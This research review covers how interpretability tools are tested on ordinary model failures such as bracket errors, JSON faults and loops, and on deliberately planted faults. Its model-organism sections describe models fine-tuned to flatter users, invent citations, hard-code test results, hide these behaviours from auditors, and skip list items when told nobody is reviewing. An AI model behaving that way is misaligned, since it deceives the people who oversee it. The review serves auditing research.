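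Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama was right almost every time for all four numbers of brackets, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. Neurons were more limited. Each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a positive or negative coefficient, so it can favour one group of tokens or the opposite group. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama had an average coefficient of −1.04 when the code needed one bracket, which favoured the one-bracket token. When the code needed four, the coefficient was +1.29, which favoured the four-bracket token but also the three-bracket one.

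Such "noisy promotion" was common, and no component promoted a token only when that token was right. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models add up many unreliable contributions, and that errors occur when faulty components outweigh sound ones.

They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads boosted, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0 to about 100 per cent for both three and four brackets. With 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100 per cent for one to four brackets, except GPT-2 Small with four. Boosting only neurons had little effect in the smaller models. Accuracy with one and two brackets did not fall, so the edit did not simply push the models towards longer bracket tokens. Boosting 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, only slightly, from 30.5 to 29.9 per cent, and raised Llama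 2's from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent.

### Whether the repair confirms the diagnosis

The steering result supports only part of this explanation. Let d(c) be the amount that component c adds to the gap between the right token's logit and the strongest wrong one. If we ignore rescaling and any effects on later components, the total gap is

D = the sum of d(c) over all components.

The model makes an error when D is negative, which means that the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. In a purely additive model, then, the claim that faulty components outweigh sound ones comes close to restating the error. Multiplying a set S of components by α changes the gap to

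D′ = D + (α − 1) × the sum of d(c) over S.

Suppose the sound heads add 4 and everything else adds −5, so that D = −1. With α = 1.3, the sound heads add 5.2 and D becomes +0.2. This repair works whether the other components are unusually harmful or the sound heads are unusually weak. It therefore confirms that the models contain heads with useful information about the brackets, but not that interference caused the error.

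A more direct test would weaken the faulty components and leave the sound ones unchanged. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, identified a good candidate in head 24 of CodeLlama's layer 27, which promotes two closing brackets even when the code needs three or four. If interference causes the errors, weakening heads like this one should raise CodeLlama's accuracy with four brackets above 87 per cent, while weakening random heads should not. Rai and colleagues don't report weakening either group of heads, or boosting random ones.

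The researchers compared their heads with those chosen by activation patching. In Pythia, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to bring accuracy to about 100 per cent, so neither set was necessary for the repair. Wang and Veitch found a similar redundancy when they edited heads for truthfulness. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting a set of ten heads nearly eliminated the errors, but accuracy fell to 4 per cent when the researchers also boosted five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions. Those five heads may well matter to the normal computation, so a benchmark should not mark a tool wrong just because boosting the heads it identifies fails to repair the error.

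The explanation also does not predict which models steering can repair. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate with four brackets, and their 60 best heads are about equally reliable, but steering fixed only GPT-2 Medium. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor". They also warn that their artificial prompts may have exaggerated the benefits of steering.

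Other researchers have studied how models get brackets right. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a circuit of 26 components that reads the open brackets, tracks which remain open and selects the matching closing bracket. Ablating its eight first-layer heads together had a far larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, so a tool that scores heads one at a time would underestimate their importance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a network's weights into smaller parts and finds that explaining one correct closing bracket takes 158 of them.

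*SMolLM* (2026) provides cleaner causal evidence from a small model that writes molecules as text. The model passes its input through the same block of layers eight times. Ablating one attention head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points but left two other kinds of error unchanged. Ablating any of the other three heads had almost no effect, whatever the pass. A smaller version of the model had no such dominant head. Researchers could use the larger model to test interpretability tools on bracket errors they cause by ablating the head, because they would know the cause. The errors the model makes without ablation may have other causes.

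### Second errors behind a formatting fault

In ordinary software, an output must satisfy many rules at once, and the first rule it breaks can hide other violations. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON that followed a schema, which specifies the required fields and their limits. A program checked each output and returned the error message to the model for another attempt if the output failed. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

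The most common fault, in 681 attempts, was a Markdown fence, a line of three backticks that marks the text after it as code. The checker expected bare JSON and rejected these outputs immediately. When Verma removed the fences and checked again, 48 per cent passed. Most of the others had a field that was too long. A second error appeared in 55 per cent of the fenced outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 but 10 per cent of those from Claude Sonnet 5, so the same label covered a different mix of errors in each model.

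The hidden errors could persist through several attempts. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had fences, and the error messages reported only invalid JSON. In 24 cases, a field was over its length limit on the first attempt and was still too long when Haiku ran out of retries. The error messages did not include the length problem until the fence was gone.

This can also make an experiment misleading. Verma tried two other prompts with Haiku, one with a firmer format instruction and one with examples. The table gives the share of attempts with each fault.

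| Fault | Original prompt | Firmer instruction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length error, as labelled | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length error, including those behind fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The last row shows that length errors became more visible but not more common. The batches differed in size and questions, so Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is best. From the labels alone, a reader could conclude that the examples fixed one fault and caused another. An interpretability researcher who ablated a "fence" feature could make the same mistake and conclude that the feature normally keeps answers short.

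Some labels also point to the wrong cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 18 length errors in 178 attempts, including notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. Verma checked the same stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, and all 18 passed, so raising the limits would have prevented these failures without any change to the network. In another part of the schema, the length limit for identifiers was part of a rule about permitted characters, so the checker reported overlong identifiers as pattern errors, even though permitting other kinds of characters would not have fixed them.

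Given these results, an experimenter building a test set should repair each visible fault and rerun the checker before assigning a cause. Otherwise, a tool could correctly explain why the model wrote a code fence but not why the software would still have rejected the answer without it.

### Valid syntax with the wrong content

Constrained decoding prevents syntax errors by blocking every token that would break the required format. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on short artificial problems, first with a prompt that asked for JSON and then with a decoder that enforced a schema. The share of valid outputs rose from 61.5 to 100 per cent, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11 per cent.

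Users lost less than these figures suggest, because many of the correct answers in the first condition were in malformed JSON that software could not have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12 to 11 per cent. The main change was that errors became harder to detect, as the share of valid outputs with wrong content rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

A calendar task shows a clearer loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a JSON command. With only a prompt, all 200 outputs were valid and 91.5 per cent were correct. Enforcing the schema kept every output valid but reduced the share of correct ones to 48 per cent. In 102 of the 104 failures with the schema, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. One command scheduled 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

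This is puzzling, because blocking invalid tokens should rarely change an output that was already valid. The decoder may have blocked harmless variations in spacing or field order, or some other setting may have differed. Ray does not isolate the cause. But the model usually gave the right duration without the constraint, so a tool reporting that the model had misunderstood the request would probably be wrong.

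Constraints did improve the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B, which was poor at writing JSON unaided, though its results also varied between two serving libraries. They lowered the accuracy of the largest model Ray tested, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 39 to 23.7 per cent. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing a schema improved results for every model it tested on 100 JSON tasks. These findings are compatible because the JSON tasks mainly reward following the schema, while Ray's problems also require the model to work out an answer.

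### Attributing a wrong token

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied attribution to failures on standard benchmarks. They start from the gap

Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of a right token,

and work backwards through the network, dividing the gap among the hidden states and finally among the words of the prompt. A positive score means that a word favours the wrong token, and a negative score means that it favours the right one. Their method, AttnLRP, uses a modified form of the gradient calculation.

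The researchers used small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (instructions about format and style), GAIA2 (long tasks with tools), MATH, and EvalPlus (programming). Four language models proposed which token in each output was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals. The researchers kept a case only if substituting another token led to a correct answer and the gap was greater than 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the substitute.

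| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share kept | Result of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | Scores for the prompt's words explained most cases |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | Scores for the prompt's words explained most cases |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | Scores for the prompt's words explained most cases |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | Many cases remained unexplained |

Most failures never reached the attribution stage, usually because no single substitute token would have corrected the answer. The researchers also excluded endless outputs, which made up 17 per cent of the IFEval failures. For GAIA2, they told the models proposing which tokens were wrong to ignore minor JSON mistakes. The study covers some violations of formatting instructions but provides little evidence about loops or malformed tool calls.

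In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction did not make a comma less likely in this model, but it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, which correctly favored a different token. Tan and colleagues classify the failure as giving too little weight to a relevant word, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

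Another case needed a graph of the hidden states. The model had to repeat a request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets. The graph shows support for both tokens growing through the layers, with "First" gaining more overall in the later ones, but it doesn't explain why "First" was a candidate. In the prompt, "First" is the next word after the request, so the model may just have kept copying. Changing that word in the prompt would test this.

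The method was least useful for arithmetic. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4", Qwen3-0.6B ranked "0" above "1", the correct next digit. The researchers think explaining this error may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

In a test of the attributions on 60 cases, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token, compared with 3.7 for a simple gradient method. This is good evidence that the scores identify influential words, although the test did not include masking random words for comparison, and the model's new first choice was not necessarily right. The test also cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that the model gave too little weight to a word in the instruction, such as "commas". Checking that requires strengthening the word's influence, because masking it would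 only weaken the instruction further.

Interpreting the results also took judgement. Two annotators assessed whether attribution had explained each failure. Before discussing their categories, they agreed on 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88 per cent of a set of programming cases. Knowing the right token makes the gap easy to define, but someone still has to decide whether a pattern of scores explains it.

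### Malformed JSON and tool calls inside the network

There is little work on the internal causes of malformed JSON. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a model's unprompted JSON errors to particular components and then tested those components against matched random controls. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) lists SAE features that are active when Gemma 2 follows an instruction to write JSON, including some for structured documents and code. It does not show which of these features, if any, matter when the JSON is malformed.

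More researchers have studied tool calls, in which a model writes a structured command for other software. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes to detect incorrect calls in 18 models. For most of the models they analysed, the probe scored a randomly chosen wrong call higher than a randomly chosen correct one more than 80 per cent of the time. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others. However, the probes read the activations at the last token of the finished call, when the error was already in the text, and most of the tests pooled syntax errors with wrong values and unnecessary calls. Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

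Intervention studies mostly concern which tool a model calls, or whether it calls one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the model to the intended tool for 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs. This result does not explain format errors, because a model can choose the right tool and still write an invalid command.

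*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) includes a random-direction control, which the bracket study lacks. The models had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. In three models, Li and Li fixed their steering directions in advance and compared each with 59 random directions of the same strength. None of the random directions did as well, which gives p = 1/60, or about 0.017, for each model.

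They also found that steering Phi-3.5 spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to, despite a net gain of 55 correct decisions. In Qwen3-8B, two methods had nearly the same net gain, but when they moved the model away from a wrong action, one reached the right action 73 per cent of the time and the other 64 per cent. Similarly, in the bracket task, a model that stops writing three brackets may write two instead of the correct four.

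## Causes planted by training or construction

Researchers who study loops or bracket errors start with a failure and search for its cause. They can also plant a fault in a network and test whether a tool finds it. This removes much of the doubt about the cause, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

### Image classifiers with known bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs in networks that distinguished birds from dogs. For one test, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly labelled 97 per cent of the backgrounds when they were shown without an animal, so it had learned to use them. For another test, they mislabelled 10 per cent of the training images.

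They applied attribution methods that display each pixel's score on a heat map. The maps highlighted the background when that was the bug, but were of little use when the labels were wrong. The map for a mislabelled training image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. As with OpenAI's goblins, the cause lies in the training, which a method that scores the input cannot show directly.

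The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether a network was fit to sell. The testers were unsure about the network with the background bug, even though its heat maps showed the problem. They firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw that its answers were wrong.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found a flaw in the background test. A network trained on those images could recognise either the animals or the backgrounds alone. Adebayo and colleagues had shown that the network could use the background, but not that it depended on it, so a heat map that highlighted the dog might have been correct.

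Zhou and colleagues' solution was to make the original content of the images useless. Suppose a researcher takes photographs of two similar species of tern, labels each one "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin, and adds a watermark to the positive ones. The birds now give no information about the labels. More generally, if each original label survives with probability r and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

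max(r, 1 − r),

which is 50 per cent for a coin toss. A network that scores 95 per cent must be using the watermark. It could also be using the absence of a watermark, so the correct answer has to include the place where one would have been.

They trained 100 networks in this way, using watermarks and four other alterations such as blurring. In the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered area. No method achieved this consistently. When the altered area covered 40 per cent of the image, the best method, SHAP, put an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

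For text, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, called for a shared collection of models with verified bugs that could occur naturally. As an example, they trained a model on film reviews after deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie". The model's accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3 per cent of reviews contained the word, so someone checking explanations for randomly chosen reviews would rarely come across the bug. Benign generation failures are easier to find because a program can pick out the outputs that need explaining.

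### Networks built around a known algorithm

Altering the data can establish which part of an input a network uses, but not how the network uses it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled network does this in two steps:

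1. An MLP writes a 1 at every position that holds an "x" and a 0 at every other position.
2. An attention head averages these numbers over all the positions so far.

For the text x a c x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The other layers do nothing, so a tool that attributes the calculation to one of them is wrong. Another example program checks whether parentheses balance. In principle, a researcher could write a version that miscounts after three open brackets, compile it, and know exactly which component produces the errors.

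However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own directions in the residual stream, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. A tool could therefore do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known algorithm but obtain more natural weights. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement Tracr programs. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component and trained the network to meet three conditions:

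1. It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If they replace the activation of an assigned component with its activation on another input, the output changes to what the algorithm would return after the same swap.
3. If they swap the activation of any unassigned component, the output stays the same.

Earlier researchers had trained networks without the third condition. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, unassigned components still affected the answers, so the intended circuit did not fully explain those answers.

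With all three conditions in place, they could label every connection in the network as inside or outside the circuit, and score a tool by how well it separates the two groups. The score is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. On 16 of the networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. Previous comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages several gradients between the two activations did about as well as ACDC.

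Edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were unusually small, possibly because they had trained until every swap gave the right output. A method that relies on gradients could therefore do worse here than on an ordinary model. When they replaced activations with their averages, only components in the planted circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, other components did too. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a tool that fails would also be unfaithful on large models. The small gradients make this inference doubtful for some of the tools they tested.

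### Language models with hidden behaviours

Each of these networks performs one small task, and none can write a list of constellations. To plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model, researchers usually fine-tune it, so they no longer know which components produce the behaviour. A model fine-tuned to have a known, unusual behaviour for use in tests is called a model organism.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with KTO, a method that also penalised confessions.

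To compare tools, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each organism. The agent could chat with the organism and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every organism and tool.

| Tool given to the agent | Runs with a correct guess |
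|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the organism's inputs and outputs. They did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest organisms, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On the organisms trained with KTO, white-box tools lowered average success by about 3.5 points.

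Some of the black-box success may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours. An organism trained on documents that describe its behaviour may produce similar text when asked to continue raw text. The tool that prompts organisms this way succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest organisms, but its advantage mostly disappeared on organisms trained on demonstrations and with KTO. A model with a natural fault would not usually have been trained on thousands of documents describing that fault.

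The white-box results reflect the agent's performance as well as the tool's. For one organism that opposed AI regulation, SAE features about regulation and criticism of government raised the number of correct runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. For another, which cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE features were for competitive-programming formats. The agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

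In AuditBench, the agent also has to find out what unusual thing the model does, whereas a loop is obvious from the output. Some of the answers include a cause in the prompt. For instance, one organism gives users only positive feedback if they work at Anthropic. But none of the answers specifies the neurons or features responsible, so the benchmark cannot show whether an attribution method has found the right ones.

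### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A tool can also succeed on an organism by detecting what its training data were about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

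They identified the words that this difference made more likely, and also added the difference to the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions. One model organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its difference made words such as "Culinary" more likely. When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism gave a method for baking a cake.

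An agent that received these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, even when the text is about something else. They tested this by replacing the activation's component along δ with its value in the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. As a control, they repeated the replacement using differences between the activations of two random tokens, which had little effect in those two models. In the third, Gemma, any replacement was disruptive, so the result for ordinary text is hard to interpret.

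Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so a model organism trained on a narrow set of examples may be much easier to interpret than a model that acquired a fault during normal development. If someone planted a looping fault by training a model only on looping answers, a tool might detect "repetition" even when the model read a weather forecast. That result would accurately describe the activations, but it would not explain why the model gets stuck on one list and not another.

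The researchers suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data to remedy this. When they used equal amounts of unrelated text and training documents, the agents' average grades fell to a level that meant identifying the general subject at best. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated text for every ten training documents was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trace could therefore have become harder to read partly because the trained behaviour was weaker.

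### The same behaviour planted in different ways

To separate these effects, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviour by different methods and adjusted the training until the organisms showed it about equally often. They made 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2 and Gemma 3. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

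The researchers used seven training techniques. Six added the behaviour to a finished model by training it on example conversations, invented documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh is closer to ordinary development. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so the researchers could change part of the original preference data and rerun the preference training. They also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by other models that showed the behaviour. Most of those other models were model organisms.

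The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour from text that did not trigger it.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success |
|---|---|
| Seven training techniques together | 41.1% |
| Changes to the original preference data only | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
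| Student of a finished model given added preference training | 6.0% |

If researchers had tested the oracle on only one kind of organism, they could have found it fairly useful or nearly useless, depending on which kind they chose. How often the models showed the behaviour cannot explain most of the difference, because the researchers had matched those rates. Changing the order of the training data also made little difference, although they checked this only for the cake organisms.

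The training technique that made a behaviour easiest to find varied with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model, so a simple correction would not work. The submarine behaviour was harder to detect when the researchers generated the examples artificially instead of taking them from existing data. The best results generally required comparison with the original model, which is often possible for a fault introduced by fine-tuning but not for one present since pretraining.

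Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing lowered success substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the rate of the behaviour constant, so mixing could not make an organism harder to read simply by weakening what it had learned. Neither group tested this explanation, and they also used different behaviours and training methods.

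Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students are hard to read because they learn the behaviour from a model's normal-sounding answers rather than from oddly written training examples. This explanation would fit the overfitting account. But all their models are small, and the students always came from a different model family than their teachers, so it is too early to say that distillation usually has this effect.

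### Checking an organism before using it

Models that show a planted behaviour at the same rate can differ greatly in the rest of their behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two of the cake organisms, which both showed the planted behaviour at a rate of about 71 per cent. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself, a benign generation failure that its makers had produced by accident.

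Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking, before using an organism to grade a tool, whether it has the planted behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the original model's. In 19 of the Lottery organisms, tools that read words directly from the activations worked better when the model had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A damaged organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

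The relationship was less consistent in a set of medical organisms trained for the study, which had biases such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Among organisms with a racial bias, the activations of those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among organisms with a gender bias, the activations of those with better conversational ability revealed less. These correlations can't predict how a given kind of damage will change a tool's score.

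The study advises against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six comparisons, mixing made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, partly because the organism copied the style of the added data. The alternative it recommends is to average the weights of the two models:

W = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

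At q = 1 the result is the organism, and at q = 0 it is the original model. One organism was biased towards recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. This bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak to use at q = 0.6. As q fell, medical accuracy relative to the original model rose from 0.82 to 0.97.

### Planting an ordinary failure

Researchers know which training data caused an organism's behaviour because they added the data themselves. A natural loop is a realistic failure, but they may never find its cause. Neither kind of test can replace the other. The Lottery results show that success on one type of organism can be a poor guide to success on another, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues obtained a null result when they tried interpretability tools on natural errors.

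An intermediate option is to plant a mundane fault, such as a loop or a failure to stop. Several studies have done part of this, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have planted such a fault in a full-sized language model and then used it to score interpretability tools.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closest to planting an early stop. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to complete only some of the items in a list when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. They then tested a way of exposing hidden behaviours by training a small, random share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than one that doesn't. For most of their five models with planted behaviours, the difference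 was clearest when they trained 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters, but for the unfinished lists it took 10 to 50 per cent. They suspect that the list format made this behaviour harder to learn. The experiment doesn't test an interpretability tool, because their method doesn't explain anything inside the network, but others could use the same model to test one.

Pipis and colleagues came closest to planting a cause of looping when they trained a small graph-travelling transformer on a few endless examples. They also cite earlier evidence that repetition in a model's output correlates with repetition in its training text, so repetitive training text may be another cause that researchers could plant.

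Researchers can also set up loops without training. *LoopGuard* (2026) includes 200 prompts that tell a model to interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and start again, then end just as another round is due to begin. These prompts make loops easy to reproduce, but a model that keeps going is arguably following its instructions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that strengthening an SAE feature in Qwen3-8B made normal answers repetitive, and weakening it reduced repetition in answers prone to looping. The researchers know exactly which direction in the activations they changed, but a test built on this edit would favour SAEs because an SAE supplied the direction. *Qwen-Scope* also reports that such features are active during harmless repetition, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question.

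A better design would plant a cause and let the failure follow from it. Training a model on looping answers teaches it the symptom directly, and would probably leave the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues describe. The disagreement over stop tokens is more suitable because researchers can reproduce it at will and no training example has to contain a loop. An experiment could proceed as follows:

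1. Start from a model whose developers have published their post-training data and code.
2. Train one copy normally. Train a second on the same data in the same order, but change the stop token in some of the examples or in the teacher's signal.
3. Confirm that only the second copy fails to stop, and that its general abilities are otherwise similar.
4. Repeat this with other training methods and model families, and match the rate of the failure between versions. Averaging weights with the normal copy might be a convenient way to adjust the rate.
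5. Give each tool the faulty model without the normal copy, then with it, and compare the resulting diagnoses with those of an investigator who has no tool.

Researchers could also cut off the normal copies' answers with a low output limit and use them as negative examples.

The experiment would show what in the training data caused the fault, but not which components of the model produce it. To find those, researchers could copy the weights of one layer at a time from the normal model into the faulty one and check whether it ends its answers again. As a control, they would copy changes of the same size from a third model, trained on the same data in a different order but without the fault. If one or two layers made most of the difference, researchers could grade attribution methods against that result. If the change were spread across the whole network, as it may well be after ordinary training,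 the experiment could grade only explanations about the training.

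## Predicting how prompt edits change ordinary errors

A good explanation of a model's mistake should help someone predict whether a change to the prompt would prevent it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a test on this idea, a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). A counterfactual here is a version of the prompt that differs from the original in one respect. As of December 2026, CHIVE appears to be the largest test of interpretability tools on mundane behaviour that nobody planted. Most of the behaviours it finds are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, but a program could not recognise them, so the pipeline needs a language model to do it.

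### From a conversation to an experiment

CHIVE has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are. If a behaviour is unexpected enough and occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed.
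3. An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and repeats this with other edits, usually 10 to 15 in all. It tests rival explanations as well as its preferred one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives a rate for each version of the prompt.
4. Opus rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations with an average of at least 8 over five ratings.

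One investigation concerned the function that Gemma-3-27B misread. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, the rounded product runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often it made this kind of error after each edit.

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
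|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The names clearly matter, and mostly as a pair, since changing either one removes most of the errors. The surrounding script does not matter.

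The agent's written explanation is less reliable than these counts. In it, the agent considers whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to be helpful, and rejects the idea because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate. Perhaps it made Gemma check the arithmetic, in which case the names are only part of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they use only the measured rates as ground truth for scoring tools. Anyone can check those rates by running the two prompts again.

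### Questions with known answers

To make test questions, Opus 4.8 goes through each investigation and picks at most two experiments that reveal the cause and at most two that count against a plausible alternative. Sonnet then describes each experiment's edit, without knowing its effect, in a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.

The researchers discard claims whose measured change falls between the thresholds of 15 and 50 points. In the Gemma example, renaming both parameters gives a true claim, because the rate fell by 83 points, and removing the rest of the script gives a false one. Asking for bugs changed the rate by 44 points, so the researchers discard that claim.

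The gap between the thresholds guards against chance. When two rates are both near one half and each comes from 30 answers, the standard error of their difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. A change of 50 points is nearly four standard errors, so chance alone would almost never produce it. The false labels are less secure. An edit that really changed the rate by 30 points would show a change of 15 or less about one time in eight.

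Three filters, all run by language models, then remove claims that would make poor questions. One drops claims whose mechanism is vague, such as that the model gives a character a certain name when a story contains certain elements. Another has an agent carry out the described edit again and drops the claim if the result does not recur. The last drops claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 survived. For Qwen3-8B, the other main model, 1,497 of 4,041 claims survived.

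The filter for vague mechanisms removes the most claims and is the most debatable. It keeps cases that make sense to a model reading about them, which could favour a predictor that only reads the conversation. But the researchers also ran the Gemma test on all 4,433 claims, and the tools did no better.

### Five calls to a tool

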